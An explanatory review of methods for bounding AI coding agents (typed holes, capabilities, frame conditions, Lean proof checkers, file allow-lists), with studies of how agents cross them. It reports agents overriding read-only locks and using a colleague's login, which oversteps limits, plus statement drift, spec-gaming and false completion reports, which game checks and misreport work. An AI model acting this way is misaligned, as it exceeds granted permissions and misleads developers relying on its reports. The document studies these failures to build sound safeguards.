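To test the checker, Zhao and colleagues wrote about 400 cases without using a model. Each combined a program with a piece of code that the compiler should accept or reject, and the compiler made the intended decision every time. This is good evidence that the implementation works, but it doesn't show how well models can work within it.

Zhao and colleagues used two existing benchmarks for this. BrowseComp-Plus contains 830 difficult questions that an agent must answer by searching a fixed collection of documents. LACUNA answered 27.1% of them correctly with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The compiler rejected 8.6% of the code snippets the model wrote, which led to an average of 0.7 retries per question, though two-thirds of the questions needed none. They conclude that the check doesn't reduce accuracy, but this result can't establish that because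 they don't report a run without the check on these questions.

The other benchmark, τ²-bench, does allow a comparison. It simulates customer-service conversations in which the agent has to use tools, for instance to change an order or a flight. The reference agent uses the same tools through ordinary calls, one at a time, without writing Scala. The table gives the percentage of tasks each system solved.

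| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ordinary tool calling | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, LACUNA | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ordinary tool calling | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, LACUNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 80.9 | 58.8 | 52.6 | 43.9 |
| Airline | 75.5 | 70.0 | 56.0 | 38.0 |
| Telecom | 100.0 | 88.6 | 15.8 | 14.9 |
| Telecom workflow | 95.4 | 83.3 | 21.1 | 24.6 |
| All 392 tasks | 90.0 | 76.0 | 33.2 | 29.1 |

The reference agent solved 90.0% of the tasks with the same model, about 55 more than the system that solved 76.0%. Zhao and colleagues describe the 76.0% as "on par" with the reference agent. That description fits the Gemini results better, although both systems solved few tasks with Gemini.

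Difficulty writing valid Scala seems to explain at least part of the loss. On the retail tasks, the compiler rejected 22.4% of DeepSeek's code, and DeepSeek averaged 7.1 retries per task. Gemini's rejection rate was 3.2% on retail but 89% on telecom, where it made almost no progress on most turns. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models have seen much less Scala than Python in training. They also used small, cheap models with reasoning turned off for this test. Stronger models would probably write better Scala, but they didn't test whether that would close the gap.

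Neither benchmark tests edits to a codebase, so the results don't show whether typed holes would stop an agent from rewriting the login code while it adds pagination, or how many useful edits they would block.

### Names in scope as permissions

A type such as `Int` describes what code returns, but in most languages it doesn't restrict what the code does before returning. The code in the balance example could have sent an email before returning its number, if a function for sending email had been available. LACUNA can control such actions with capabilities. A capability is a value that code must hold to perform a given effect, such as reading a file or using the network. Code can't create a capability itself, so it has to receive one from the surrounding program.

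Scala's capture checking, an experimental opt-in feature, records in each type which capabilities a value can use. With it, the names available at the hole become the agent's permissions. For example, an agent testing page 13 of the order list may need to insert ten thousand invented orders. If the developer gives the hole a capability for writing to a private test database but none for the shared one, the agent can insert the orders only into the private database, where they don't affect anyone else. A developer can also grant a capability for one step and withhold it for the next, or put the `agent` call inside a separate function that receives only what the agent should use.

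Capture checking also prevents the agent from keeping a capability for later. In one example, a block of code grants permission to read files. The agent may read a file inside the block and return its text. But if it returns a function that would read files after the block ends, the compiler rejects the code, because the function would still have the permission.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a similar design in Haskell, where types already show whether code has effects. In this system, an agent that must return an `Int` can only calculate. It can't change a variable, print a message or delete a file, because any of these would give the code a different type. An agent that needs files must return a special type that permits file access, and must use a `Path` value that stands for one folder and everything in it. The agent can narrow that permission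 to a single file, but it can't reach another folder by writing out a file name, because plain text doesn't count as a `Path`. The hole "return an `Int`" therefore restricts an agent much more in Haskell than in ordinary Scala.

These restrictions apply only to code that goes through the compiler. An outside program needs no capability, so Zhao and colleagues recommend a safe mode that stops the agent's code from starting one. But coding agents do much of their work by running outside programs, including test suites and version control. To bring such an agent within this scheme, the developer would have to replace the command line with specific functions, such as one that only runs the shop's tests.

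The method also needs a compiler that checks types and tracks effects, which rules out ordinary Python and JavaScript. And the developer has to choose the permissions well. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, the compiler enforces whatever scope the developer grants, but can't determine which permissions the task needs. It also can't check whether the agent has used a permitted tool for the right purpose.

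Permission to change something can also be too coarse. To add pagination, the agent may have to change the function that fetches orders, which the accounting export also uses. No type or capability mentioned so far requires the export to return what it returned before. The developer therefore needs a way to state what must stay the same.

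## How can a specification say what must stay unchanged?

A specification states what code must achieve, but code can achieve it and still change things that the developer wanted left alone. Suppose the order page keeps three variables: the page number that a member of staff asked for, the number of orders per page, and the position of the first order to show. The developer gives the agent one goal:

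start = (page − 1)·size

If somebody opens page 7 and each page holds fifty orders, start should become 300. The agent could instead write code that sets page to 1 and start to 0. This meets the goal, because 0 = (1 − 1)·50, but it overwrites the requested page number, so staff always see the first page.

The developer could add that page and size must keep their old values, but listing every unchanged variable doesn't work for a whole program. The tutorial for OpenJML, a tool that checks Java programs, calls this approach impractical, partly because a piece of code doesn't have access to all the variables that its callers do. A frame condition instead names only what may change, and everything else must stay the same.

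### Morgan's specification statement

The computer scientist Carroll Morgan made the frame part of the specification. Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner (1988), in *On the Refinement Calculus*, write a specification statement as

w : [pre, post]

Here pre is a condition that holds before the code runs, post is the condition the code must bring about, and w is the frame, the list of variables that may change. For the order page, the developer would write:

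start : [page ≥ 1 ∧ size ≥ 1, start = (page − 1)·size]

The trick now fails because it changes page, which is not in the frame. With page fixed at 7 and size at 50, only start = 300 meets the goal. If the developer added page to the frame, the specification would allow the trick again. In a smaller example from Morgan and colleagues, x : [true, x = y] means the same as copying y into x, but x, y : [true, x = y] also permits copying x into y, or setting both to some third value.

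The formal definition shows why this works. Let R be any condition that someone might want to hold afterwards. The statement guarantees R if

pre ∧ (∀w · post ⇒ R)

In words, pre holds now, and R is true for every choice of values for the frame variables that makes post true. If R is "page = 7" and only start is in the frame, the statement guarantees R whenever page is already 7, because only start can change. If page is in the frame too, the statement no longer guarantees R, because the values page = 1 and start = 0 make post true and R false.

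Morgan and colleagues also give two laws about changing a frame. Adding a variable x to the frame leaves the meaning the same as long as the postcondition also requires x to equal its old value, so a frame is shorthand for the long list that OpenJML's tutorial warns against. Code that meets a statement with a small frame also meets the same statement with a larger one, so whoever fills the gap may change less than the frame permits without asking anyone, but not more. *Programming from Specifications* (Morgan, 1990) covers developing programs from specifications at greater length, with case studies that include a mail system.

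### The same idea in Dafny

Dafny is a programming language with a verifier, which tries to prove before the program runs that the code meets its specification. In Dafny, the frame is a `modifies` clause:

```
class OrderView {
  var page: int
  var size: int
  var start: int

  method SetStart()
    requires page >= 1 && size >= 1
    modifies `start
    ensures start == (page - 1) * size
  {
    start := (page - 1) * size;
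  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, the `ensures` line is the postcondition, and the backquote picks out a single field of the object. If the agent replaced the last statement with `page := 1; start := 0;`, the verifier would reject the assignment to `page`. If the clause were `modifies this`, which covers every field of the object, the verifier would accept the replacement.

According to the reference manual for Dafny, a method without a `modifies` clause may not change any existing object, and no wildcard permits changes to everything. The method may still change its local variables and any objects it creates. The rule forbids writing to a protected field and then restoring the old value, which some other specification languages allow.

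This frame limits what the program may change while it runs, but not what the agent may change in the program's text. An agent that can edit the file could widen the clause to `modifies this` or delete the `ensures` line. The specification therefore needs its own protection, and the best-developed methods for this come from machine-checked proof.

### Filling a proof without changing the theorem

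Lean is a language for writing programs and mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Its users mark a missing proof with the word `sorry`:

```
def start (page size : Nat) : Nat := (page - 1) * size

theorem next_page (page size : Nat) (h : page ≥ 1) :
    start (page + 1) size = start page size + size := by
  sorry
```

The theorem states that each page starts where the last one ended. The agent must replace `sorry` with a proof. It may not change the statement or add axioms, which are claims that Lean accepts without proof.

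An agent that can't find a proof could make the task easier, for example by adding the assumption `size = 0`. Both sides of the equation are then 0, so the proof is correct but only covers a shop that shows no orders per page. The agent could also leave the theorem as it is and change the definition above it to `page * size`. Each page still starts where the previous one ended, so the theorem remains true, but page 1 now skips the first fifty orders. The frame therefore has to exclude both a theorem and the definitions it uses.

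Proof is the clearest case because most users will accept any valid proof if the statement, definitions and axioms are fixed. Lean's kernel, a small program, can check a proof's validity without human help.

Agents do alter statements in practice. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, supervised agents that translated a long proof about quantum computing into 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days. They use the term "statement drift" for changes to the formal statement that occur when a proof is difficult, such as an extra assumption or a weaker conclusion, and that leave the original claim unproved. In one case, the source paper equates an operator with a formula, but an early draft defined the operator as that formula, so there was nothing left to prove. In another, the draft assumed the existence of the object that the proof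 was supposed to construct.

Such changes made the project look almost finished. On 29 April, only the main theorem still contained an explicit `sorry`, but 114 of the 283 target statements and definitions were not fully formalised. When the team restored the intended statements, the number of `sorry` markers rose from one to ten. Counting these markers is therefore a poor measure of progress unless the statements around them are protected from changes.

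The same thing happens in ordinary mathematical prose. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving open problems, reports that models sometimes restricted the domain or proved a special case, then presented the result as a proof of the original theorem.

### Comparing the result with the original

A successful build is not enough to rule this out, since Lean compiles files that contain `sorry`. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because they relied on the placeholder. Lean's reference manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends a tool called Lean's *Comparator* for high-stakes cases. It works as follows:

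1. The developer writes a trusted challenge file with the theorem and a `sorry`. The agent supplies a separate solution file.
2. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, so that the agent's code can't alter the challenge or the checker.
3. It checks that the theorem, and every definition the theorem's statement uses, is the same in both files.
4. It checks that the proof uses only axioms on a permitted list, normally Lean's three standard ones. This also catches `sorry`, which Lean implements as an axiom that can prove anything.
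5. It runs the whole solution through the kernel again.

Jason Rute (2025) had asked on a forum for Lean users for a checker of this sort, which would compare an untrusted agent's proof with a reference statement. A quicker tool, described in *AXLE* (2026), makes similar comparisons but doesn't defend against code that tampers with Lean's internal records. According to its documentation (Axiom Math, *verify proof*), the tool takes an optional list of theorems that may still contain `sorry`, so a developer can accept part of the work while other gaps stay open. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) uses a language model for the comparison instead, and gives an added variable as an example of a changed statement. A model may overlook such a change, which a program can detect reliably.

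Some gaps require the agent to write a definition as well as a proof. In Comparator's own example, the developer asks the agent to define an answer, true or false, and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to it. The agent can define the answer as "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove the equivalence in one step. This changes nothing that the specification fixed, but it doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true. The tool's documentation therefore requires a further check, by a person or by other means, whenever the agent fills in a definition.

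### Whole repositories of verified code

Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) applied a frame to entire codebases in *Vero*. They translated 43 real projects into Lean and asked agents to write the code and prove that it met 2,705 specifications. Markers enclose the places where agents may write. The grader copies only the text between the markers into a fresh copy of the project, which discards all other edits, including any that weaken a specification.

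The grader also rejects proofs that use axioms outside a permitted list, which happened 368 times. Typically, the agent had let Lean's compiler evaluate a claim instead of having the kernel check it. The claim was often true, and most of these proofs weren't attempts to cheat.

Agents could still change what a specification meant without editing it. Lean lets programmers define what "less than" means for each type of value, and a new definition can take priority over the standard one. Ye and colleagues show how an agent could use its permitted region to define "less than" so that every such comparison of decimal numbers is true. That definition would apply throughout the project, including inside the frozen specifications. They added a separate screen for tricks like this because neither the markers nor the axiom list detects them.

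Protecting a specification also doesn't make it a good one. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model trained to write Dafny code learned to exploit weak specifications. One of them exposed a helper function that computed the answer, so the model could earn full reward by returning the helper's result. In Vero, three agent configurations replaced a 409-line algorithm for matching items at the lowest total cost with 164 lines that try every possible matching. The new code would be far too slow for real use, but it met all 19 specifications, none of which ruled out slow code.

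### Frames for ordinary code

Few web shops have machine-checked specifications, but a developer can apply the same idea to files. The files play the part of Morgan's variables, and the agent's session plays the part of the program that changes them. A frame for the pagination task might be:

```
change   orders/OrderList.scala
change   orders/order-list.html
add      tests/orders/
```

Everything not on the list must stay as it was. Checking this is simple, because version control records which files a patch touches. If F is the set of permitted changes, the harness accepts the patch only if

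changes(patch) ⊆ F

The check doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it did. Lean's public benchmark, LeanEval, has a command that works this way. If a solution is submitted as a patch, the command permits changes to two named files and any change to Lean files in one folder. The patch may also add most text documents, but not edit them. As in the list above, each entry specifies an operation as well as a path.

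The check covers only the final patch. If the agent adds a debugging line to the login code and then removes it, the patch passes, although Dafny's stricter rule would forbid the equivalent write. Such a temporary edit is usually harmless in a private copy of the code. This limitation matters more for actions that never appear in the patch, such as inserting invented orders into the shared database. Blocking those actions requires capabilities or similar controls rather than a list of files.

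A list of paths is also coarse. The agent may change anything in `OrderList.scala`, so it could drop cancelled orders from the page without leaving the frame. Markers around part of a file, as in Vero, would narrow what the agent may change.

A developer can also freeze a function's signature, which is its name, the inputs it takes and the type of its result. Freezing the signature of the function that fetches orders keeps its callers compiling, but it can hide a change in what they receive. If the agent can't add a page size as an input, it might put the limit of fifty inside the function. The accounting export would then stop at fifty orders without causing a compile error. If the agent had added a required input instead, the type checker would at least have flagged the export.

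Protected tests cover behaviour, which signatures don't. The harness can restore the original tests before running them, so that an agent can't pass by editing them. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, uses a stricter grader that rebuilds the program from the agent's source files and runs it under a restricted account that can't read the expected outputs or write the score. These measures stop tampering, but code can still special-case known test inputs, and tests don't protect behaviour they don't exercise. Protection can also block the requested work. If an old test checks that the order page lists every order, adding pagination correctly will make it fail, so the developer has to exempt that test.

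### A permitted edit with effects elsewhere

The most serious weakness of all these frames is that an edit inside the frame can change behaviour outside it. For example, the agent may edit the order-fetching function in a file it is allowed to change, and so alter the export that calls the function from a file the agent never touches. Comparing the patch with the list would not reveal the problem.

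Dafny deals with part of this problem by also tracking what code reads. A function must list the existing objects it depends on in a `reads` clause. If a method writes only to other objects, the verifier can conclude that the function's result is unchanged. Most programming languages don't record these dependencies, so neither the developer nor the agent can easily see that the export depends on the function.

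An alternative is to put the frame around behaviour instead of text. For the export, the condition would be

export_new(d) = export_old(d) for every database d

*Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) uses conditions of this form. Its agents try to make programs faster and may change algorithms and data structures, provided they prove in Lean that the new program gives the same results as the original. Nobody has to write a specification, because the old program serves as one. Pagination is harder because the order page's behavior is supposed to change. The developer would have to exempt that page and require equality everywhere else.

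Without proofs, the harness could run the old and new versions on the same copy of the database and compare their replies at every endpoint except the order list. This covers only the inputs tried, and the harness would need to filter out harmless differences such as timestamps. But unlike with a test, the developer doesn't have to think of the export in advance or know what its output should be. For the shop, this would probably catch more unwanted changes than a longer list of protected files.

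### When the frame is too narrow

A strict frame can also block edits that the task needs. If the frame leaves out a page that calls the order list in the old way, the agent can't update that call. The agent might then leave the page broken, or keep a second copy of the old code in a file it may edit. The copy stays within the frame, but the shop has two versions to maintain.

A specification statement is feasible if, whenever its precondition holds, some choice of values for the variables in its frame (those allowed to change) makes its postcondition true. Morgan and colleagues call x : [true, y = 0] infeasible because it requires y to become 0 but lets only x change. Developers can sometimes check feasibility for three variables, but not for a codebase they haven't fully read, so they will often leave variables that need to change out of the frame.

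The usual reply is that the agent can ask for a wider frame. Work on proofs suggests that it needs a formal way to ask. *AI4SLT* (2026), which presents a Lean library for the theory of machine learning, reports that three target statements were false, although AI reviewers had passed them several times. The agent didn't identify the fault, and kept reporting `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and proposing ever larger restructurings until a person built counterexamples. The project now treats a persistent `sorry` as a reason to recheck the statement.

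While preparing their benchmark, Ye and colleagues let an agent submit a proof that a specification was false or impossible to meet, or that two specifications contradicted each other. In one project, one rule required a decoder to accept the "=" sign and another required the decoder to reject it. This process exposed 38 faulty specifications in nine of the 43 projects, and people reviewed each case before the team repaired it.

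Lu and colleagues instead used written notes, each recording the paper's claim, the obstacle, a proposed correction and the consequences for other results. A person decided whether to change the statement or repair the proof. Some of the 25 notes led to corrections in the published theorem itself, which would have been impossible if the statement had been permanently frozen.

A coding agent's request could follow the same pattern by stating the line it needs to change, the error that occurs if the line stays the same, the proposed edit, and what else uses that line. The developer could then allow changes to that one line rather than to the whole file. But if the original frame is far too narrow, the agent could make so many requests that the developer develops approval fatigue.

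The agent also has to know that it needs to ask. A page that calls the order list the old way produces an error, which the agent can show to the developer. The accounting export produces no error, so an agent that hasn't looked for other callers has no reason to ask.

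## Do agents keep to a boundary that has been stated?

A harness can check a patch against a list of permitted files, but most developers state a boundary in words and rely on the agent to follow it. They write "only change the order page" in the request, or put a rule in a file that the agent reads when it starts. In the session logs, developers complained most often about violated constraints, but the logs can't show how often agents kept to a constraint, because few developers mention a rule the agent followed. A controlled study can measure this, because the researchers know the boundary and can check every run against it.

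### Filling in one missing function

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that comes close to giving an agent a single gap to fill. The researchers deleted the code inside working functions from public Python projects, leaving each function's signature and a short description of what it should do. They then asked an agent to complete the function, naming only the function and its file. A program compared the result with the original project and flagged changes outside the missing code.

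In the web shop, the developer might delete the code inside `orderPage` and leave the description "Returns the orders for one page, newest first". The agent may write any code inside the function, but the task gives it no reason to change the description.

Each combination of harness and model attempted 600 of these tasks. OpenHands, smolagents and Agno are open-source harnesses. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the agent changed something it should have left alone.

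| Harness and model | Description | Signature | Other code in the file | Another file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 59.33 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.17 | 3.33 | 6.33 | 3.17 |
| smolagents, GPT-5 | 50.50 | 0.17 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| Agno, GPT-5 | 31.00 | 0.17 | 15.50 | 0.17 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

The agents almost always kept the signature. Even when Do and colleagues included other kinds of task, such as moving a function to a different file, no combination changed more than 4.5% of signatures on average. The agents kept descriptions much less often. One plausible reason is that changing a description causes no error that would prompt the agent to restore it, whereas changing a signature can break the code that calls the function.

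Many of these changes are probably harmless, since Do and colleagues count any difference, however small, and rewording a description doesn't change what the program does. But a description may be the only record of what a function is for. Suppose the function that fetches orders has the description "Returns every order; the accounting export depends on this", and an agent shortens it to "Fetches orders". The next agent to edit the function won't see the warning about the export.

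GPT-5 in OpenHands changed 32% of descriptions when it only had to return the finished function, 62.5% when it edited the file itself, and 83.5% when the request told it to use the rest of the project as context. Seeing more of the project may have led it to make the descriptions consistent with the rest. But the 83.5% result came from different functions, so the wording of the request may not explain the whole increase.

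Claude Code and Sonnet 4.5 were tested only together, so the results can't show which of the two kept the descriptions intact. In the other three harnesses, both the model and the harness seem to affect how many descriptions were changed. GPT-5 changed more than Gemini 2.5 Flash or Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder in every harness, and each model changed the most in OpenHands. Agno's lower rates are harder to interpret because it often left files that Python couldn't parse.

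Claude Code did worse when it had to manage files. It altered a function's text in 30% of those tasks, although only half of them involved moving a function. All four models date from 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

### Written rules against narrower tools

The requests in this test only implied the boundary. Do and colleagues next tried stating it. They added twelve rules to the prompt, one of which told the agent to alter only the target component and "leave all other content intact". They compared these rules with three other measures:

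- Progent, a system that blocks forbidden operations. For these tasks, Do and colleagues set it to allow changes to the target file and no other.
- Five special editing and search tools. One of them replaces the code inside a named function and keeps the existing description, so the agent supplies the fill and the tool puts it in the right place.
- CODE-KIT, their own system, in which a second model reads the request and gives the agent only the rules and special tools that the task needs.

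They ran the comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the percentage of function-completion tasks in which the agent changed the description.

| Measure | smolagents | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.83 | 20.17 |
| Written rules | 12.17 | 29.67 |
| Progent | 12.00 | 22.17 |
| Special tools | 0.00 | 4.33 |
| CODE-KIT | 0.00 | 4.00 |

The written rules made little difference in smolagents, and in OpenHands the rate rose. Do and colleagues explain that the rules asked for precise edits, but the agent had only general-purpose tools, such as one that overwrites a whole file. The wording may also have contributed, since an agent told to complete a function and leave "other content" alone could reasonably think the description is part of the function. Blocking changes to other files didn't help because the description is inside the permitted file, and a boundary defined only by file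 paths can't protect part of a file.

The special tools eliminated the problem in smolagents. In OpenHands, the agent sometimes bypassed them because it could still use the ordinary editor and the command line. A narrow tool is therefore a reliable boundary only if the harness also removes the broad ones.

The written rules helped somewhat across the benchmark. In OpenHands, the share of tasks in which the agent changed an unrelated file fell from 15.22% to 10.67%. An agent can easily tell whether it is in the wrong file, but has more trouble judging which lines of the right file belong to the task.

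Do and colleagues report that CODE-KIT reduced misbehaviour by 52% in smolagents and by 32% in OpenHands. Each figure is an average over eleven kinds of fault. About half of each reduction comes from two of them, reading the wrong files and failing to do the task, and neither involves crossing a boundary. A language model judged whether the agent had done the task, and it agreed only weakly with people (Cohen's kappa was 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

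If those judgments are roughly right, CODE-KIT led to more failures in one harness, smolagents. The share of function-completion tasks judged as failures rose from 10.33% to 22.67% there, but fell from 45.17% to 19.83% in OpenHands.

### The same task with and without a stated limit

Researchers can isolate the effect of a written limit by running the same task twice and changing only the statement of the limit. *Overeager Coding Agents* does this with the OverEager-Gen benchmark. Each scenario is an ordinary request with a trap, a step that looks sensible but goes too far. For example, when the request is to tidy a folder, the trap is deleting an old settings file that holds the only copy of the live passwords. After each run, a program checks the agent's commands and the remaining files to see whether the agent took that step.

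The researchers also wrote scripts that imitate a cautious, a moderate and an overeager agent. They kept a scenario only if the cautious script could finish the task without triggering a trap and the overeager one could not, so every instance of overreach was avoidable.

Each of 76 scenarios had two versions of the request, which differed only in whether they included a block headed "Scope of consent". Claude Code ran both versions with three models. With Zhipu's GLM-4.6, it overreached in 0.0% of scenarios with the block and 17.1% without it. With MiniMax-M2.7 the rates were 3.9% and 21.1%, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 they were 3.9% and 15.8%.

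The researchers present this mainly as a warning to benchmark builders. If the request spells out the limits, the agent can check each step against the text instead of working out what the user would want, so the test measures reading rather than judgment. For developers, the result is encouraging, because adding one paragraph prevented most of the overreach.

Both readings can be right, but they imply different things about limits the developer forgets to state. If the agent infers from a stated limit that this developer wants a small, careful change, it may also be careful with the accounting export. If it only checks its actions against the wording, a statement about the login code protects only the login code. A study could separate these possibilities by stating some limits and giving the agent a reason to cross an unstated one.

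The effect was much smaller in the full benchmark of 500 scenarios, which also varies the wording, the files and the traps. With GLM-4.6, Claude Code overreached in 14.4% of scenarios that stated no limits, 12.2% of those that hinted at them in a README, and 11.8% of those that stated them openly. With MiniMax-M2.7 the rates were 13.2%, 12.2% and 10.1%. Differences this small could be due to chance.

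The researchers say that the other variations dilute the effect and that their 76 hand-picked scenarios give an upper limit on it. But varying the wording and the files should make an average effect harder to detect, not smaller. It seems more likely that stating the scope helps a great deal in some situations and very little in others. With about 167 scenarios at each level, the GLM-4.6 results are consistent with a true reduction of up to about ten percentage points, but not with one of 17.

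Results on the smaller set are also unstable. When the researchers repeated part of it with a different random seed, the rate for MiniMax-M2.7 without the consent block was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. The effect goes in the same direction across the models, but its size is very uncertain.

Agents sometimes ignored even an explicit limit. In one scenario, the request stated what was out of scope, and a README in an old folder contained the words "do not delete". OpenHands with GLM-4.6 treated the folder as leftovers and deleted the README, along with a database script that the company had to keep for compliance.

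### Questions, and a locked file

Lim and Neo tested newer models in more realistic conditions, with a method they call Continuation Audits. They took 100 real Claude Code sessions, cut each one partway through and had a different model continue as the agent. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, simulated the developer and the results of the agent's commands. They tested three models in three situations per session, for a total of 900 audits.

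The audits start from real sessions because models may behave better when they suspect a test. This seems to have worked. When a judge model compared the continued sessions with other real sessions, it picked the continued sessions as more realistic 42% of the time. It picked the original sessions they came from 43% of the time in the same kind of comparison. The tested model voiced suspicion in only five of the 900 audits.

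In one situation, the simulated developer asked only "how" and "why" questions and never requested a change. Moonshot's Kimi K3 edited files in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. All three had a general instruction to "make the smallest change that correctly accomplishes the user's request". This implies that a question calls for no change, but doesn't state it explicitly.

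In Kimi K3's most serious case, the developer asked why the program silently used a fallback instead of stopping, and whether this might create a duplicate task. Kimi K3 agreed with both criticisms and edited three files. It also made a change the developer had not mentioned.

These rates depend on what counts as an edit. A person checked ten of the judge model's verdicts and agreed with seven, for a kappa of 0.44. In the other three, the agent had changed only comments or documents, which the person didn't count as edits. Lim and Neo kept the broader definition, which covers any change to a file. They may have found only about half as many edits if they had counted just those that affect the program, since the person would have accepted an estimated 55% of the cases the judge flagged across all the sessions. That estimate is based on very few sessions.

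In another situation, the developer requested a change that required editing a read-only file, and the edit failed. The request appeared to permit an edit that the lock appeared to forbid. In 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, depending on the model, the agent overrode the lock or tried to. Many of these agents treated the lock as a fault to repair, which is understandable because people do lock files by accident.

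Lim and Neo then repeated the same 100 sessions after adding a rule to CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions, that agents must not edit read-only files or change their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped to 0 violations each, but Kimi K3 still had 13.

This rule held much better than the twelve rules in the function-completion test. The models were newer, and the rule was easier to apply because it forbade a recognisable action and the failed edit drew attention to the lock when the rule mattered. The rule against changing other content left the agent to decide what "other" meant, and no error followed if it decided wrongly. So "Don't edit `invoices.scala`" should work better than "keep your changes minimal", though neither study compared the two kinds of wording directly.

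Kimi K3's 13 cases vary in seriousness. In one, it acknowledged the rule as a firm constraint and then wrote, "I need to work around it". In another, it began to override the lock, but then reread the rule, left the file alone and put its change in a file it was allowed to edit. The judge counted both cases the same way, although the outcomes are very different for a developer.

The verdicts on the locked file are more trustworthy than those on questions. A person checked ten of the locked-file verdicts, could decide eight, and agreed with the judge on all eight. But the commands were simulated, and DeepSeek models played the developer, judged the results and powered one of the three tested agents. Lim and Neo didn't test a Claude model, although all the sessions came from Claude Code.

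In a third situation, the agent's own login failed and a colleague's valid login was available. No rule mentioned the colleague's login, yet agents used it in only 1 to 6 of 100 sessions. Some agents never came across it, so the rate among those that did is higher. Even so, the difference from the locked-file case suggests that agents respect some unstated limits far better than others. A developer's written rules are most valuable for the limits that agents don't respect by default.

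### When the written rule is wrong

Agents can also follow a written rule too readily. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI on projects whose instruction files disagreed with the code. Claude Code's choices matched the existing code only 7.5% of the time, and Codex CLI's 0.8%. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote working code to fit the instructions, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

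Adding one sentence meant to make agents follow the code raised the rates to 94.4% and 88.3%, and Codex CLI stopped rewriting existing code. Suppose the shop's instruction file still says every list uses infinite scroll, although the team switched to numbered pages a year ago. Without such a sentence, an agent might build the order list with infinite scroll and even convert the customer list back to it.

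A rules file can also lead an agent to invent requirements. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) gave four agents the same one-page rules file and checked their work with hidden tests. The agents rarely tried to cross the experiment's security limits. But one agent's score on the hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it, because the agent had added a requirement that the task didn't contain. Its own tests passed, and it reported the task as complete. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

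*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) measured compliance with single instructions and found that the results were strongly bimodal, falling into two separate clusters instead of around one typical value. The average effect of a rules file is therefore a poor guide to any particular rule in it. A developer who wants to rely on one line, such as "never change the export", would have to test that line.

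### What the harness and the model contribute

*Overeager Coding Agents* also ran the full set of 500 scenarios in four harnesses, for about 7,500 runs. For the three models that ran in every harness, the overreach rate was between 5.4% and 27.7% in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, but between 0.2% and 4.5% in OpenHands. The researchers attribute the lower rate to OpenHands asking before it continues. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks, so it didn't avoid overreach simply by doing less.

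However, the researchers had switched off interactive confirmation in OpenHands, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Approval prompts therefore can't explain the gap, and some other feature of OpenHands must, such as its built-in instructions, its tools or a tendency to end its turn with a question. The result is only weak evidence that approval prompts help.

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with some of the same researchers, found the opposite ranking. It ran four harnesses with five models, 500 times per combination. Agents overreached in 19.51% of the 10,000 runs, and OpenHands was the worst harness, averaging 36.16%. The table shows the percentage of runs with overreach in each study for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which both used.

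| Harness | *Overeager Coding Agents* | Qu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7 | 19.60 |
| Codex CLI | 5.4 | 11.20 |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4 | 11.00 |
| OpenHands | 1.1 | 42.80 |

Much of the reversal probably comes from the scoring. In the newer study, a run also counts as overreach if the agent leaves behind a new file or deletes an existing one. This rule catches harmful deletions that the traps miss, but it counts a forgotten scratch file the same as a deleted password file. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that the rule also flags changes a user would have accepted.

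Their scenarios also blur the boundary. To put pressure on the agents, the researchers altered the requests, sometimes by adding a phrase such as "Feel free to clean up anything else", which most people would take as permission. Of the 26 scenarios that triggered overreach in nearly every combination tested, 11 belong to a type whose text explicitly or implicitly permits the action. The system also chose scenarios that had triggered overreach before. As Qu and colleagues say, the rates therefore measure how often overreach can be provoked under this definition, not how often it happens in normal use.

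Qu and colleagues calculated that the harness explains 56.1% of the variation, the model 20.8%, and particular pairings of harness and model the remaining 23.1%. GLM-5, for example, overreached in 8.00% of runs in Claude Code and 57.20% in OpenHands. The three shares depend heavily on OpenHands, whose high rates depend on the file-counting rule. Both studies found that changing the harness can change an agent's behaviour a great deal, but a developer couldn't use them to choose the safest harness.

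Neither study shows what approval prompts would add, because nobody was there to answer them. Prompts should help most with actions that a harness can recognise, such as deleting a file or writing to a shared database, because the harness can stop these even if the agent has misread its scope. They are less useful for a changed description or a silent limit on the accounting export. The agent makes both with an ordinary edit to a file it may change, and a developer who has already approved edits to that file won't see a separate prompt.

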